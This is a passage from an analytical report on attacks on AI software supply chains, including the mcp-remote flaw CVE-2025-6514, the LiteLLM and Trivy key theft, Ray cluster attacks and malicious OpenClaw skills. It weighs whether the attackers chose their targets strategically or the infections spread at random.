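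CVE-2025-6514 is a flaw in mcp-remote, a connector that lets desktop assistants use tools on other servers. The security company JFrog disclosed it in July 2025, after the maintainer had released a fix, and showed that the flaw, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, could give an attacker control of the user's computer. JFrog reported that mcp-remote had been downloaded more than 437,000 times. Help Net Security describes it as used by hundreds of thousands of developers, but the number may be lower because one developer can account for many downloads.

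JFrog reported no attacks either. An attacker could use the flaw only by getting each user to connect to a hostile server or by interfering with an unprotected connection. That extra work for each victim can make a mass attack unprofitable at any scale. LiteLLM's attackers avoided it because each user's own computer fetched the malicious version. This difference could explain why one component led to a huge theft and the other did not, even though both had many users.

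The lack of reported attacks on these two flaws is weak evidence in either direction. The disclosures describe what the companies knew at the time and cannot rule out later or undetected attacks. Even if attackers exploited flaws in AI software at the 6.4% rate that Jacobs and colleagues found for published vulnerabilities in general, there would be about an 88% chance that neither flaw was exploited.

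### Random spread or strategic choice?

The next table applies the signs that distinguish strategic attackers from random spread to each case.

| Case | Signs of strategic choice | Signs of random spread | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy and LiteLLM | Attackers moved from supplier to supplier and chose how to use stolen keys | Only projects that ran the malicious Trivy could lose keys to it; users were infected if they updated at the wrong time | Mixture |
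| Package worms | Attackers broke into a release system to publish malicious code | The worm infected every package that a stolen key could change | Chosen start, then random spread |
| UNC6780's use of stolen keys | Attackers tested keys, explored accounts and sold access | Which keys they held depended on who had installed the malware | Strategic choice |
| Ray, 2023–24 | Attackers picked a product with valuable computing power | Any exposed cluster would do | Mixture |
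| Ray, 2025 | Attackers removed rivals and limited their activity | Compromised clusters searched for new ones | Mixture |
| OpenClaw skills | One campaign filled a fast-growing marketplace and aimed at cryptocurrency users | Little, since the skills did not copy themselves | Strategic choice |
| ShadowMQ and CVE-2025-6514 | No known campaign | No known outbreak | Cannot be scored |

These scores are based on descriptions of how the attacks worked. None of the investigations counted attempts on several products before and after a patch, and none plotted infections over time. PyPI's download count for LiteLLM depends on how often people normally install the package, so it would rise steadily even if no infected machine infected another.

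In March, the attackers moved on to Checkmarx, LiteLLM and Telnyx after Aqua had removed the malicious version of Trivy. This looks like strategic switching, but they may have had the keys for these later attacks since the first day and might have used them anyway. Aqua's clean-up also didn't drive them away, since they were back in its systems on 22 March.

Whether the attackers chose LiteLLM for its popularity depends on which other packages they could have compromised. The malicious version of Trivy ran in many projects' build systems and may have collected publishing keys for dozens of packages. If LiteLLM was the most popular of these, the attackers probably considered how many users it had. If they used every key that worked, they had no preference, and LiteLLM stands out only because so many people had installed it. Investigators with access to the stolen files could check this by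 comparing download numbers for all the packages whose publishing keys the attackers held in March, including keys they never used.
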